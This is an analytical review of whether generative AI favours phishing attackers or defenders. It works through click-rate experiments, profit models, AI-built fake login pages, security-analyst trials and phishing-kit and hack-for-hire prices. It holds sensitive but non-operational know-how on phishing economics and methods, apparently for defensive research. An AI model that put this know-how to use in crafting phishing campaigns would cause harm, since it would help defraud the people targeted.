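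Two hypothetical cases show how AI might help one side more than the other. If 1,000 employees each have a 1% chance of clicking a phishing link, someone will almost certainly click. AI that writes better emails can hardly improve the attacker's chances, while a filter that cuts each employee's risk to 0.1% lowers the chance of any click to 63%. In the second case, an attacker must pass five barriers, each with a 50% chance of success, so the overall chance is about 3%. AI that raises the attacker's chance at each barrier to 70% lifts the total to about 17%, while defensive AI that lowers it to 30% cuts the total to about 0.2%, so the attacker has more to gain in percentage points.

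But the result is different in the second situation if we compare the attacker's cost per successful attack. The attacker's AI makes each attempt about five times as likely to succeed, while the defender's AI makes it about 13 times less likely, so the attacker would need about 13 times as many attempts per success. The defender, who was already ahead, therefore gains more. Garg and Dev present this idea as a hypothesis and offer no data for it.

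Garg and Dev also predict that criminal markets will become more concentrated, with a few large groups selling complete services to many smaller ones, even as more people enter cybercrime. One unreliable supplier can disrupt a criminal group's work, so the group has a reason to do more of that work itself, and AI can supply skills it used to buy, such as customer support. But AI could also make these markets less concentrated, because a small group that can use a general-purpose model to write its own phishing pages has less reason to rent them from a large supplier.

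### What each argument predicts

All these arguments have observable consequences, although some of the data would be hard to collect.

| Claim | What the data would show if it were true |
|---|---|
| Clear success signals and cheap mistakes favour attackers (NCSC) | Defenders save much less on changes to live systems than on reversible tasks such as sorting mail, and attackers' savings exceed both |
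| Attack work compresses more readily (National Academies) | Paid hours per successful attack fall faster than paid hours per incident handled |
| Weak organisations adopt AI late (Murphy and Stone) | Losses rise mostly among poorly defended organisations, and criminals attack smaller targets than before |
| Defenders can't afford the best models everywhere (Withers) | Break-ins cluster in systems that the owners left unchecked to save money |
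| Defenders can find and repair flaws first (National Academies) | New releases contain fewer serious flaws, and each further hour of AI search finds less |
| Delays and friction favour defenders (CSET) | Attacks speed up everywhere, but losses rise less at banks that delay payments than at similar banks that don't |
| Automation makes skilled attacks worse (Maschmeyer) | Defenders catch AI-run intrusions sooner than similar human ones, especially in well-protected networks |
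| AI helps the side that is behind (Garg and Dev) | Attackers gain most against strong defences, and defenders gain most where attacks used to succeed easily |
| Criminal markets concentrate (Garg and Dev) | A few services account for a growing share of phishing sites and sales |

A rise in the number of attacks would do little to settle whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because nearly everyone on both sides of the debate, including Maschmeyer, expects AI to make attacks more numerous.

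### Where the disagreements lie

Some of the disagreement is about timing. The National Academies expect attackers to gain first and think defenders could gain later, and Guo and colleagues largely agree. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer describes short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. Chismon thinks AI agents can't yet be relied on for defence, and the NCSC is working on systems that may change this. Evidence that attackers gained in 2026 would therefore fit nearly all of these views.

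They also write about different attackers and targets. Maschmeyer's argument is mostly about states attacking large, well-funded organisations, but he expects cybercrime to receive a "major boost" because criminals can use common tools against victims with poor security. Murphy and Stone predict something similar for trailing-edge organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) likewise suggests that well-resourced defenders may gain while others fall further behind. An average across all defenders could hide this difference, for example if large banks spend less on fraud while small firms lose more.

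In cybercrime, which side AI helps more depends on whether it can replace a large part of what attackers spend, including on cash-out, and whether defenders need a person to approve most of their important decisions. It also depends on how quickly protection reaches people who don't buy it themselves, through mail providers, browsers and automatic updates. For software flaws, it also matters whether fixes reach users before exploits do.

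Martin reported in September 2026 that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have been fixing flaws in time. Attackers may also have lacked the people and money mules to exploit them, or needed a few more months to do so.

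## What AI saves attackers in phishing experiments

Researchers test AI phishing by sending people harmless imitations of attacks and counting who clicks. These experiments can measure how convincing the messages are and how much labour they take, but not what cash-out costs, since nobody loses any money. Most of them study spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to the recipient.

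### The 2024 experiment and its profit model

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed estimate of the saving. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. One group received an ordinary scam email, and 12% clicked on the link. Another received an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an AI tool looked up each person online and wrote them a personal email, all without human help, and 54% clicked. For the fourth, the researchers corrected the AI's work where they thought it necessary, and 56% clicked.

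Two of the researchers also timed themselves doing the tool's job by hand for four targets. Finding the information took 23 minutes on average and writing the email another 10, or about 34 minutes per target. The tool did the same work for roughly four cents of computing. It produced accurate and useful profiles of 88% of the participants and described the wrong person in 4% of cases.

A criminal would probably get fewer clicks, because the participants had signed up for a study with a $5 reward and were expecting marketing emails. They had also told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, which helped the tool find them.

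The groups were also small, with about 25 people each. At that size, a measured click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%, so the AI emails could have been much better or worse than the human ones. A formatting mistake may also have affected the result. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered much more text than intended. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

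Heiding and colleagues then estimated what a phisher would earn:

profit per target = payoff × chance of a click × conversion rate − (hourly wage × hours spent + other costs)

They set the payoff at $136 per success, based on an industry estimate. The wage is what the phisher could earn in an ordinary job, either $34.55 an hour in the United States or $5.47 in Russia. Each email also costs one cent for web domains, plus four cents for computing if AI does the work. They found no credible figures for how many clicks lead to money, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing. The median was 2.35%, and rates ranged from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink.

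At the median rate and the Russian wage, an AI email brings in $1.72 on average and costs 14 cents, including nine cents for a minute of human time. An expert's email brings in about the same but takes 30 minutes, so it costs $2.75 and loses about a dollar.

Building the AI tool took about 260 hours, which Heiding and colleagues valued at $62 an hour, or $16,120. At medium conversion, a phisher makes $1.58 per target and needs 10,213 targets to earn that back. Heiding and colleagues put the break-even point at 2,859 targets with high conversion and 54,123 with low conversion. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that a phisher who could otherwise earn $5.47 an hour pays a developer $62. If the developer also earned $5.47, the tool would cost about $1,400 and pay for itself after about 900 targets at medium conversion. A phishing service could also build one tool and spread its cost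 over many customers.

Heiding and colleagues report that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Cost per success is a better basis for comparison, because a ratio of profits can become very large when one of them is close to zero, and at medium conversion the human expert makes no profit. At medium conversion and the Russian wage, the model's figures imply a cost per success of about $216 for the human expert and $11 for AI, a 19-fold gap. The $11 leaves out the cost of building the tool, which would add about $13 per success in a campaign against 100,000 people.

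### How firm the 19-fold gap is

The human experts wrote one email, about research jobs open to students of any subject, and sent it to everyone in their group. The profit model nevertheless assumes 30 minutes of labour for each recipient. If those 30 minutes are divided among 25 recipients, labour costs 11 cents per person and each success costs about $9, slightly less than with AI. The researchers measured 34 minutes for individually researched emails, which the experts in the trial never sent, so the model combines the labour cost of individually researched emails with the click rate of a group email.

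Heiding and colleagues point out that a single text is unlikely to work on a larger, more varied audience. But a phisher could write a new text for every 25 people, and each success would still cost about $9. On these figures, human writing is cheaper than AI whenever a phisher can use the same text for at least 21 people.

The AI figure is also questionable. The paper says the automated tool needs no human time, yet its cost calculation includes a minute per email. Without that minute, each success costs about $4. For emails that a person corrects, the paper gives two times, 2 minutes 41 seconds in its description of the measurements and 4 minutes 24 seconds in the profit table. The cost per success is about $22 with the shorter time and $34 with the longer.

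The model also omits the work of turning a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. If cash-out costs $100 per success with or without AI, the human expert's cost rises to $316 and the AI's to $111. The gap shrinks to less than threefold because AI reduces only part of the total. But $100 is a high cost for a theft of $136. If the phisher pays a money mule 10%, as in Florêncio and Herley's example, cash-out costs $13.60 and the gap is still about ninefold.

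The results also depend on the assumed wage. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), the journal version by Heiding and colleagues, keeps the click rates but replaces the Russian wage with a global average of $2.25. This lowers the break-even points slightly, to 2,832, 9,878 and 45,860 targets. It also narrows the gap in cost per success, because AI saves less money where labour is cheap. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with conversion held at 2.35%.

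| Assumption changed | Human expert, per success | AI alone, per success | Human cost ÷ AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (wage of $5.47 an hour) | $216 | $11 | 19 |
| US wage of $34.55 | $1,357 | $50 | 27 |
| Global average wage of $2.25 | $89 | $7 | 13 |
| No human time for AI emails | $216 | $4 | 54 |
| 25 people share one human email | $9 | $11 | 0.8 |
| Cash-out costs $13.60 per success | $229 | $25 | 9 |
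| Cash-out costs $100 per success | $316 | $111 | 2.8 |

The 2024 paper concludes that AI increases attackers' incentives far more than it benefits defenders. Heiding and colleagues also tested AI as a phishing detector, but their conclusion depends heavily on a profit model, and changing one assumption in that model can eliminate the attacker's saving.

### Trials on whole universities

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial at a public university with about 9,000 employees. Lateral phishing means sending messages from a hijacked account inside the victim's organisation. The AI-written emails worked about as well as those written by communications professionals, and better in a scenario based on current events. Student workers clicked and entered data more often than people in any other job.

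The trial supports Heiding and colleagues' finding that AI can match human writers, but it doesn't suggest a large saving, because it used only a few templates and each could serve many people. Half an hour of writing at $5.47 an hour, spread over 1,000 recipients, costs less than a third of a cent per recipient.

The trial also recorded whether people entered their login details after clicking. The profit model has no separate figure for this step because its conversion rate covers everything between the click and the money. Bethany and colleagues cite a study of real phishing by Oest and colleagues, in which at least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. That figure is close to the highest of the three marketing rates, so the median rate may be too low for successful criminal campaigns.

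A higher conversion rate lowers the cost per success by the same proportion for the human and the AI, so the 19-fold gap doesn't change unless each success has a cost of its own, such as cash-out. At a 7.42% conversion rate, the modeled cost per success is about $68 for the human and $3.50 for AI. Adding $100 per success for cash-out makes the human's cost only 1.6 times the AI's. If the cash-out cost stays the same, criminals who are better at turning clicks into money therefore gain less from cheaper emails.

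*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with a person who researches each target separately, which the 2024 experiment did not do. The trial covered 7,741 employees of a German university. The paper mentions three larger trials, with 9,129, 23,743 and 36,699 participants, but none of those trials tailored its emails to individuals.

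| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each personalised email, five on research and two on writing. The AI system took about 45 seconds of computing and cost less than three cents per email. Czybik and colleagues emphasise that AI personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but this is partly because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, while personalised ones could only go to staff who had some. Among the smaller number of staff with public information who received generic emails, about 5% clicked on the human-written one and 7% on the AI-written one. AI personalisation therefore raised the click rate among similar people by a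 factor of about 1.5 to 2.

With the wage, domain cost and conversion rate from Heiding and colleagues' model, these results give a cost per success of about $114 for human personalisation and $16 for AI. This sevenfold gap is much smaller than the one in the 2024 experiment because the person worked faster and got more than twice as many clicks as the AI. If the attacker spends a minute checking each AI email, the AI cost per success rises to $54 and the gap shrinks to about twofold.

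Generic emails are the cheapest option, at about $10 per success compared with $16 for AI personalisation, because nearly 2,000 people receive the same text and the domain is almost the only expense. A criminal with an unlimited list of bank customers would have little reason to personalise, as long as generic emails still get through the filters. Personalisation makes more sense when the number of targets is limited. At the measured rates, an attacker who emails all 1,000 employees of one company would get about 41 clicks with a generic message and 104 with AI personalisation. Human personalisation would get 242 clicks but take about 117 hours.

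Several features of the trial probably kept the click rates low. The university trains its staff regularly and had warned them a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. The system also used small models that ran on a single graphics processor, and ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the targets in an informal comparison. But the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through. This may have made little difference, since its security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed them to the attacks.

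Human emails also did better in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by Heiding and others with 112 participants. Czybik and colleagues report that up to 79% of recipients clicked on the human emails and up to 44% on those from GPT-4. None of these email trials used a frontier model from late 2026, which might match or beat the human rate of 24.2%. Even if AI reached that rate at the same price, its cost per success would fall from $16 to about $7, a small saving if cash-out costs $100.

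### How much personal detail helps

More information about a target doesn't always lead to a better email. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of AI-personalised emails into three groups by the length of the profile the AI had written about them. About 12% of those with short and medium profiles clicked, but only 6% of those with long ones did. The researchers found that with long profiles the AI paraphrased more and strayed from the facts about the person. Recipients with long profiles may also have been more careful, though they clicked on generic emails only slightly less often than the others.

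Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, controlled the amount of information more directly. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for details about their jobs, had GPT-4o write phishing emails from their answers, and collected 1,436 ratings. Of the four levels of personal detail, the first mentioned only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project. People said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses at the first level and 43.0% at the fourth. The second and third levels were not clearly different from the first.

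If real clicks rose in the same proportion, an attacker would need about a quarter fewer emails per success. But the participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, and what people say they would do in a survey can differ from what they do at work. They had also supplied the personal details themselves, whereas a criminal has to find out who works with whom and on what. Mistakes in these details can raise suspicion, as they did for one participant who received an email about lesson plans but whose job didn't involve any. About a third of the comments on personalisation were negative, mostly because details were wrong or vague.

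The most personal emails might also give the attacker more time, because a company's security team can't warn other employees about an email that nobody reports. Among responses in which people did not choose to open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personalization to 28% at the highest, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%.

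*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social media data to personalise emails. Participants rated these emails 4.17 for realism on average, compared with 3.77 for real phishing emails. They also found the more personal emails less suspicious. These ratings are opinions about emails, so they can't be converted into a cost per success.

### Fake websites

Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PHISHGEN*, tested whether AI could build a working phishing site without a person editing the code. They had 14 models imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and the US bank Wells Fargo, and the models produced 28,121 pages that displayed properly. When the researchers entered invented passwords, only 38.7% of these pages saved them.

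The most common failure, in 41% of the pages that didn't work, was accepting the password but never saving it. A beginner might not notice this and could waste a whole campaign. The pages also weren't very good imitations. Participants rated their similarity to the real site at an average of 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 18.2% of the pages had a recognisable logo.

For comparison, Ji and colleagues examined 64 phishing kits that criminals had used against the same four brands. Of these, 57.8% worked, and 42.2% had a recognisable logo. Three of the strongest AI models produced working pages more often, at rates between 70.9% and 89.7%. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the kits, because the researchers couldn't check 13 of them, in which nobody had filled in the address for receiving stolen data. Of the kits they could check, 73% worked, a higher rate than the weakest of the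 three models.

The price of AI is hardly an obstacle to making phishing pages. The cheapest commercial model cost about $0.002 per page and the most expensive, GPT 5, about $0.71. GPT 5 also refused more often than most models, and only about a third of its pages worked, so each working page cost about $2, which is still little for a page that can deceive many people. The attacker's time for testing and replacing faulty pages probably costs more than the AI. The study left out the cost of hosting, domain names and replacing sites after takedowns.

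AI can't save criminals much when they imitate popular brands, because they already copy phishing kits cheaply. Ji and colleagues cite a finding by Lee and colleagues that kits sharing the same landing page appeared on 47 domains on average. AI could save more for a criminal imitating a small bank or local company for which no kit exists. Ji and colleagues chose famous brands because models may know less about obscure ones, so their results may not apply to the targets where criminals would benefit most.

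## What AI saves defenders in detection and response

AI can help a phisher by lowering the cost of each successful attack. It can help a defender's analysts work fewer hours, miss fewer attacks or chase fewer false alarms, and the defender's customers may lose less money. The shift is measured by comparing costs at a fixed level of loss, so saved hours count in full only if losses don't rise. Better detection also counts, because the company could spend less on other defenses until losses return to their old level. The trials below measured hours and accuracy but not losses.

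### How well AI recognises phishing

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether AI could recognise phishing. They gave the sender, subject and text of 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and asked it how likely each email was to be suspicious. The model flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and none of the 18 legitimate ones.

The detection rate depends heavily on the mix of emails. Claude caught all 301 phishing emails that AI models had written from the researchers' instructions, and all nine written by human experts. Its ten misses were all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails from online databases, so it caught only 81% of those. Ordinary phishing is cheap to send in bulk, so 81% may be closer to what a mail provider would see. Even that figure could be too high, because some of the database emails may have been in Claude's training data.

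The false-alarm result is much weaker because only 18 of the emails were legitimate. Zero errors on those 18 is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%, since a filter with that rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.85^18) of classifying all 18 correctly.

### What false alarms cost

Even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work for defenders, because most email is genuine. Suppose a company receives a million emails and 1% of them are phishing. A filter with Claude's detection rate catches 9,725 of the 10,000 phishing emails. If it also flags 1% of the 990,000 genuine emails, it raises 9,900 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong.

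Suppose also that an analyst takes two minutes to check an alert and earns $34.55 an hour, the US average wage in Heiding and colleagues' profit model. Checking all 19,625 alerts takes 654 hours and costs about $22,600, or $2.32 for each phishing email caught. The table shows how the cost changes with the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false | Cost of checking all alerts |
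|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 9% | $12,300 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 50% | $22,600 |
| 15% | 148,500 | 94% | $182,200 |

Heiding and colleagues' test is compatible with all three rows, so it says little about what the filter would cost to run.

A mail provider would avoid most of the cost of checking suspicious messages by moving them straight to a junk folder, but thousands of people would then have to notice that an invoice or a job offer was missing. The provider also has to pay for the model, which costs $1,000 per million emails at a tenth of a cent each, or $10,000 at one cent each. AI saves money only if the total cost, including the cost of missed attacks, is lower than with the provider's existing filter.

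### Which defences depend on wording

Older filters often rely on an email's wording, which AI can easily change. In *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten detectors, five from academia and five from industry. Nine did worse on AI-written emails than on human-written ones. The detector that did best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on AI-written phishing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

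Some of that fall may reflect other differences between the sets of emails. A cleaner comparison used the same 1,600 phishing messages, rewritten in different ways. The detector ScamLLM scored 0.57 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms, but only 0.01 when an AI model could rephrase more freely. Results also varied between detectors. One caught only 7.4% of the phishing emails written by a DeepSeek model, while another caught 87.8%.

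Two differences between the tests may explain why these results seem to conflict with Claude's perfect score on AI-written phishing. Chen and colleagues ran the detectors as released, without retraining them on the new emails. Claude was also given the sender's address, which it often cited as a reason for suspicion and which better writing doesn't change.

Chen and colleagues cover defences that examine message content or people's requests to AI models. The table adds sender authentication and passkeys, which do neither.

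| Defence | What it checks | Does better writing help the phisher? |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Spelling, punctuation and style | Yes |
| Model of persuasion | Urgency, claims of authority, requests for passwords | Often, though he still has to ask for something |
| Screening by an AI provider | What users ask the model to write | No, but he can disguise the request or use another model |
| Sender and link checks | Whether the address and link fit the supposed sender | No |
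| Sender authentication | Whether the domain's owner authorised the message | No |
| Passkey | Whether the login request comes from the genuine site | No |

Sender authentication stops a phisher from forging a bank's real address if the bank and the mail provider both enforce it, but he can still register a similar domain or write from a hijacked account. A passkey is a secret key, usually stored on a phone or computer, that works only with the genuine website, so a customer fooled by a fake email can't use her passkey to log in to the fake site. The phisher can still persuade her to send him money, or ask for her password if the bank still accepts one.

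AI does little to lower the cost of passkeys, so passkeys add little to defenders' savings from AI. They can reduce attackers' savings from AI, because a more convincing phishing email is less useful if it can't get the attacker a working login.

### Trials with security analysts

Large organisations often have a security operations centre, a team that investigates alerts and suspicious emails. Several of the controlled trials of AI in this work come from Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant called Security Copilot. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave the assistant to half of their participants. All participants had to summarise an incident, analyse a script, write a report and work out how to respond.

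A survey of research on security alerts, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), reports that the 149 novices in Microsoft's trial were 26% faster and 7% more accurate with Copilot. It classes the trial as a vendor's evaluation of its own product, without independent replication. Novices' accuracy gains are much larger in other accounts: 35% in Microsoft's marketing material and 44% in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. These accounts may use different measures or mix up separate trials, since Microsoft also tested 147 security professionals. The time saving is more consistent across the accounts than the gain in accuracy.

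A similar Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found that administrators with the assistant needed 30% less time and were 35% more accurate.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the trial most relevant to phishing, which involved 167 professional analysts and emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Only about 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so analysts would normally spend most of their time on harmless ones. Microsoft's AI agent sorts the reports first and closes those it considers harmless. But in the trial, analysts judged all 25 emails in their queue, and Bono calculated what would have happened if they had seen only the ones the agent flagged.

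With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the sample. Microsoft's larger internal tests suggest that the agent catches about 80% of malicious emails and that about 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. At that accuracy, the gain is fivefold. It falls to threefold if 20% of reported emails are malicious instead of 12%, because analysts have fewer harmless emails to skip.

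About four-fifths of the gain came from skipping emails. Analysts with the agent weren't significantly faster at judging the whole queue, and both groups took about two minutes per email. (The paper gives these times in seconds, apparently by mistake.) Those with the agent spent about 50% longer on the malicious emails, which suggests that they didn't simply accept its warnings.

With a fivefold gain, analysts spend 80% less time per malicious email found, but the saving applies only to this task. If sorting reported emails makes up 10% of a security team's cost, the team's total cost falls by 8%, before counting the cost of the agent.

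The agent may also let more attacks through. At 80% accuracy, analysts working with it would have caught 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts working alone. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at four percentage points, which is not statistically significant. But with just over 50 people in each group, the trial was too small to rule out a real difference. A four-point difference would mean 40 more missed emails for every thousand malicious ones reported, and the cost of those misses could offset some of the saved labour.

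In other tests, AI judges alerts by itself. An agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) detected 97% of real incidents, missing 14 of 475. The paper gives 85 to 90% as typical for experienced analysts. The agent also raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. At these rates, if one alert in a hundred were real, the agent would flag about 274 of every thousand alerts, and 264 of those would be false. Analysts would still have over 700 fewer alerts to read.

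*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) shows why such tests need many real attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 attacks in one set of alerts but only four of the five in another. In the smaller set, each missed attack lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

### Evidence from live operations

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built for a university's security centre. When an alert comes in, the assistant looks up the devices and internet addresses involved, then drafts a report for an analyst to check. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. The researchers estimate that it saved the three main users 30 to 50% of their time.

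That estimate relies on the analysts' memories of how long alerts took them without the assistant. One analyst closed alerts in a median of 7.6 minutes with the assistant, compared with an estimated 15 without it. Another took 20.6 minutes, having estimated 8 for a routine alert and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the assistant, and may have picked those it handled well. But the recorded times included interruptions, which makes the saving look smaller than it was.

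*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compares 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using about 95,500 incidents. By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents in 30% less time relative to the comparison group, but this result was only just statistically significant, and there was no clear difference in the first two months. The analysis left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which may be the most expensive ones.

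Bono and colleagues warn that Copilot may not have caused the whole difference. An organisation might buy it after receiving a bigger security budget, and also hire analysts and train its staff. The organisations that expect the largest benefit are the most likely to buy it, so others might save less.

The same problem affects vendor surveys that link AI with fewer or cheaper breaches. For example, one government organisation that uses Copilot told the research firm Forrester in an interview that its risk of a security incident was 50% lower, but nobody can tell from an interview what would have happened without AI.

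An invented example shows how AI can appear to save money even if it does nothing. Suppose a survey covers 100 well-run companies, whose breaches cost $3 million each, and 100 badly run ones, whose breaches cost $5 million each. If 80 of the well-run companies use AI but only 20 of the badly run ones do, the average breach costs AI users $3.4 million and non-users $4.6 million. The $1.2 million difference comes entirely from how well the companies are run. Good managers may buy AI early and also keep better backups and install updates sooner.

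Surveys that ask only about breaches also miss the attacks that defenders prevented. If AI stopped many small breaches but few large ones, the average cost of the remaining breaches would rise, even though companies lost less in total. The comparison should include the price of the AI and the time spent running it.

### Adoption and human approval

Analysts save little time if they have to repeat the AI's work to check it. In the university study, analysts used the assistant on only three alerts in the first four weeks. It described its findings in words, and they couldn't be sure it hadn't made something up. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the original sources, which analysts could check at a glance. In the last four weeks, analysts used it for nearly half of all alerts.

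Analysts also knew things that the assistant didn't. The assistant was unsure about 15 alerts involving a type of network tunnel, but analysts closed them as harmless because students at the university often set up such connections. In 34 of the 108 cases, analysts deleted the assistant's recommended action but usually kept most of its report. Banstola and colleagues had limited the assistant to reading data, so its mistakes could waste analysts' time but couldn't disconnect anyone.

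Human approval doesn't always catch the AI's mistakes. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent wrongly call a malicious email harmless missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who judged the same kind of email without the agent. Paying people to check everything the agent has cleared is expensive and catches fewer mistakes than one might hope. Having them check a random sample without seeing the agent's verdict would cost less and show how often the agent is wrong.

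A company also has to recover the cost of building or buying the system. Two doctoral students worked in the university's security centre as part of a 14-month study to develop the assistant, though they also did ordinary shifts and research. If a similar tool cost only $16,120 to build, as Heiding and colleagues' phishing tool did, and saved six minutes per alert at $34.55 an hour, it would pay for itself after about 4,700 alerts. A large security centre might reach that within months, but a small firm with 20 alerts a week would need four and a half years. Small firms are more likely to benefit from a tool whose cost they share with others.

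The UK's Cyber Shield programme could spread some of these costs across many organisations. In July 2026 the NCSC set out plans for "red" AI agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). The plans also include scanning British networks for flaws, sharing warnings between organisations and automatically blocking known malicious domains. Blocking a phishing site for everyone could save each organisation from detecting it separately, and a mistaken block is easy to reverse.

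Changes to live systems are harder to automate, since the NCSC argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Cyber Shield's agents would work under the control of the organisations that own the systems, The Record reports. According to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*, they would first identify threats and only later move towards automated repairs. The NCSC admits that the programme faces "significant delivery challenges", Muncaster reports, and plans to start with government and critical infrastructure. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* gives a five-year target for making it operational, so it can't yet count as a saving for defenders.

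## What phishing-kit prices and criminal forums show

If generative AI has made phishing tools cheaper to produce, the prices criminals pay for them should have fallen. Criminals also discuss their work on forums, where researchers can look for signs that AI saves them time or money. Both kinds of evidence come from real criminals rather than volunteers in an experiment, but they are easy to misread.

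### When a price reveals a cost

A price is a good guide to cost when sellers compete and the product stays the same. Suppose several developers sell equally good phishing kits, and supplying a kit costs each of them $50, including pay for writing the code, updating it and helping customers. A seller who asks $100 will lose customers to one who asks $60, so the price should settle near $50. If AI lowers the cost to $30, competition should bring the price down towards $30. A seller without competitors could keep charging $100, and anyone tracking only the price would miss the saving.

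The price can also stay at $50 while the kit gets better. If a new version gets past two-factor authentication, the buyer's cost per success may fall.

Phishing kits only partly meet these conditions. Copying a kit costs almost nothing, so leaked copies compete with the original. Bijmans and colleagues searched phishing sites with publicly accessible files and 50 Telegram channels, and collected 70 Dutch kits, which belonged to only ten families. One seller advertised fake pages for several Dutch banks at €75 a week. A phisher who made money from 20 victims that week would pay less than €4 per victim for the pages, so even a large change in the rental price would hardly affect his total costs.

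A low price can also mean that a tool no longer works well. Hughes and colleagues note that criminals often give scripts away once the scripts become less effective, so a kit that drops from $100 to nothing may simply be out of date.

### What buyers really pay

Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019), in *Hack for Hire*, tested advertised prices by trying to hire 27 services that offered to break into email accounts. They asked each service to hack the Gmail account of a person they had invented. They report prices of $100 to $500 per account, though some advertisements asked for less. Ten services never replied, nine turned the job down, three were scams and only five tried to break in.

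Those five services attacked 11 accounts and succeeded with five.

| Service | Advertised price | Price charged |
|---|---|---|
| A, first job | $230 | $307 |
| A, third job | $460 | $460 |
| B | $383 | $383 |
| C | $92 | $100 |
| E | $123 | $383 |

The successful jobs cost $327 on average, 27% more than the advertised $258. The cheapest was incomplete, because Service C supplied a password but wanted more money to get past two-factor authentication, then stopped replying once the researchers had paid.

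Hack-for-hire prices are closer to a cost per success than phishing-kit prices are. A kit buyer still has to find victims, and many of his attempts will fail. The hack-for-hire services that failed asked for no payment, so the price of a successful hack has to cover failed attempts as well as labour, equipment and profit.

The prices also give some idea of how much defences add to an attacker's costs. One service raised its quote from $307 to $690 when it learned that the account had two-factor authentication. Service A's price for a Gmail account rose from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018. At that point it charged $77 for an account at Mail.ru, a Russian provider. Mirian and colleagues suggest that stronger protection and a shrinking market can both push prices up. But services B and C kept their prices stable over the same period, so the rise at service A is weak evidence that Gmail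 had become harder to attack.

The market was also small. Google found 372 accounts that services A, B and E had targeted over seven months in 2018. All three used the same automated method to log in and download the victim's email, so they may have shared a supplier and competed less than their separate advertisements suggested.

Repeating these purchases would be a good test of AI's effect, because four of the five services relied on tailored phishing emails, which AI can now write for a few cents. If the price of breaking into an equally well-protected account has barely changed, writing the emails was probably never a large part of the cost.

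Some free phishing kits contain a backdoor, hidden code that sends the stolen data to an extra address, probably the kit author's. Cova, Kruegel and Vigna collected 503 kits in 2008 and analysed them in *There is No Free Phish*. They found backdoors in 129 of the 353 kits from sites offering free downloads and in 61 of the 150 kits from live phishing sites. Twenty of those 61 used addresses that also appeared in the free kits, which suggests that phishers had put them online without noticing the backdoor. Kit authors disguised the addresses, for example by replacing each letter with one a few places further along the alphabet.

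Suppose a phisher uses a free kit to collect 100 card numbers and could earn $10 from each. If hidden code in the kit also sends the numbers to the kit's author, who uses half of them first, the kit has cost the phisher $500. An AI model that found the code would save him that money, but the price of the kit would still be zero.

### Why the average kit price more than doubled

According to Group-IB's *How much is the phish?*, the average price of a phishing kit rose by 149% in 2019. Paganini (2020), who reprinted the security company's full release, gives averages of $122 for 2018 and $304 for 2019. The number of sellers grew by more than 120% over the same period.

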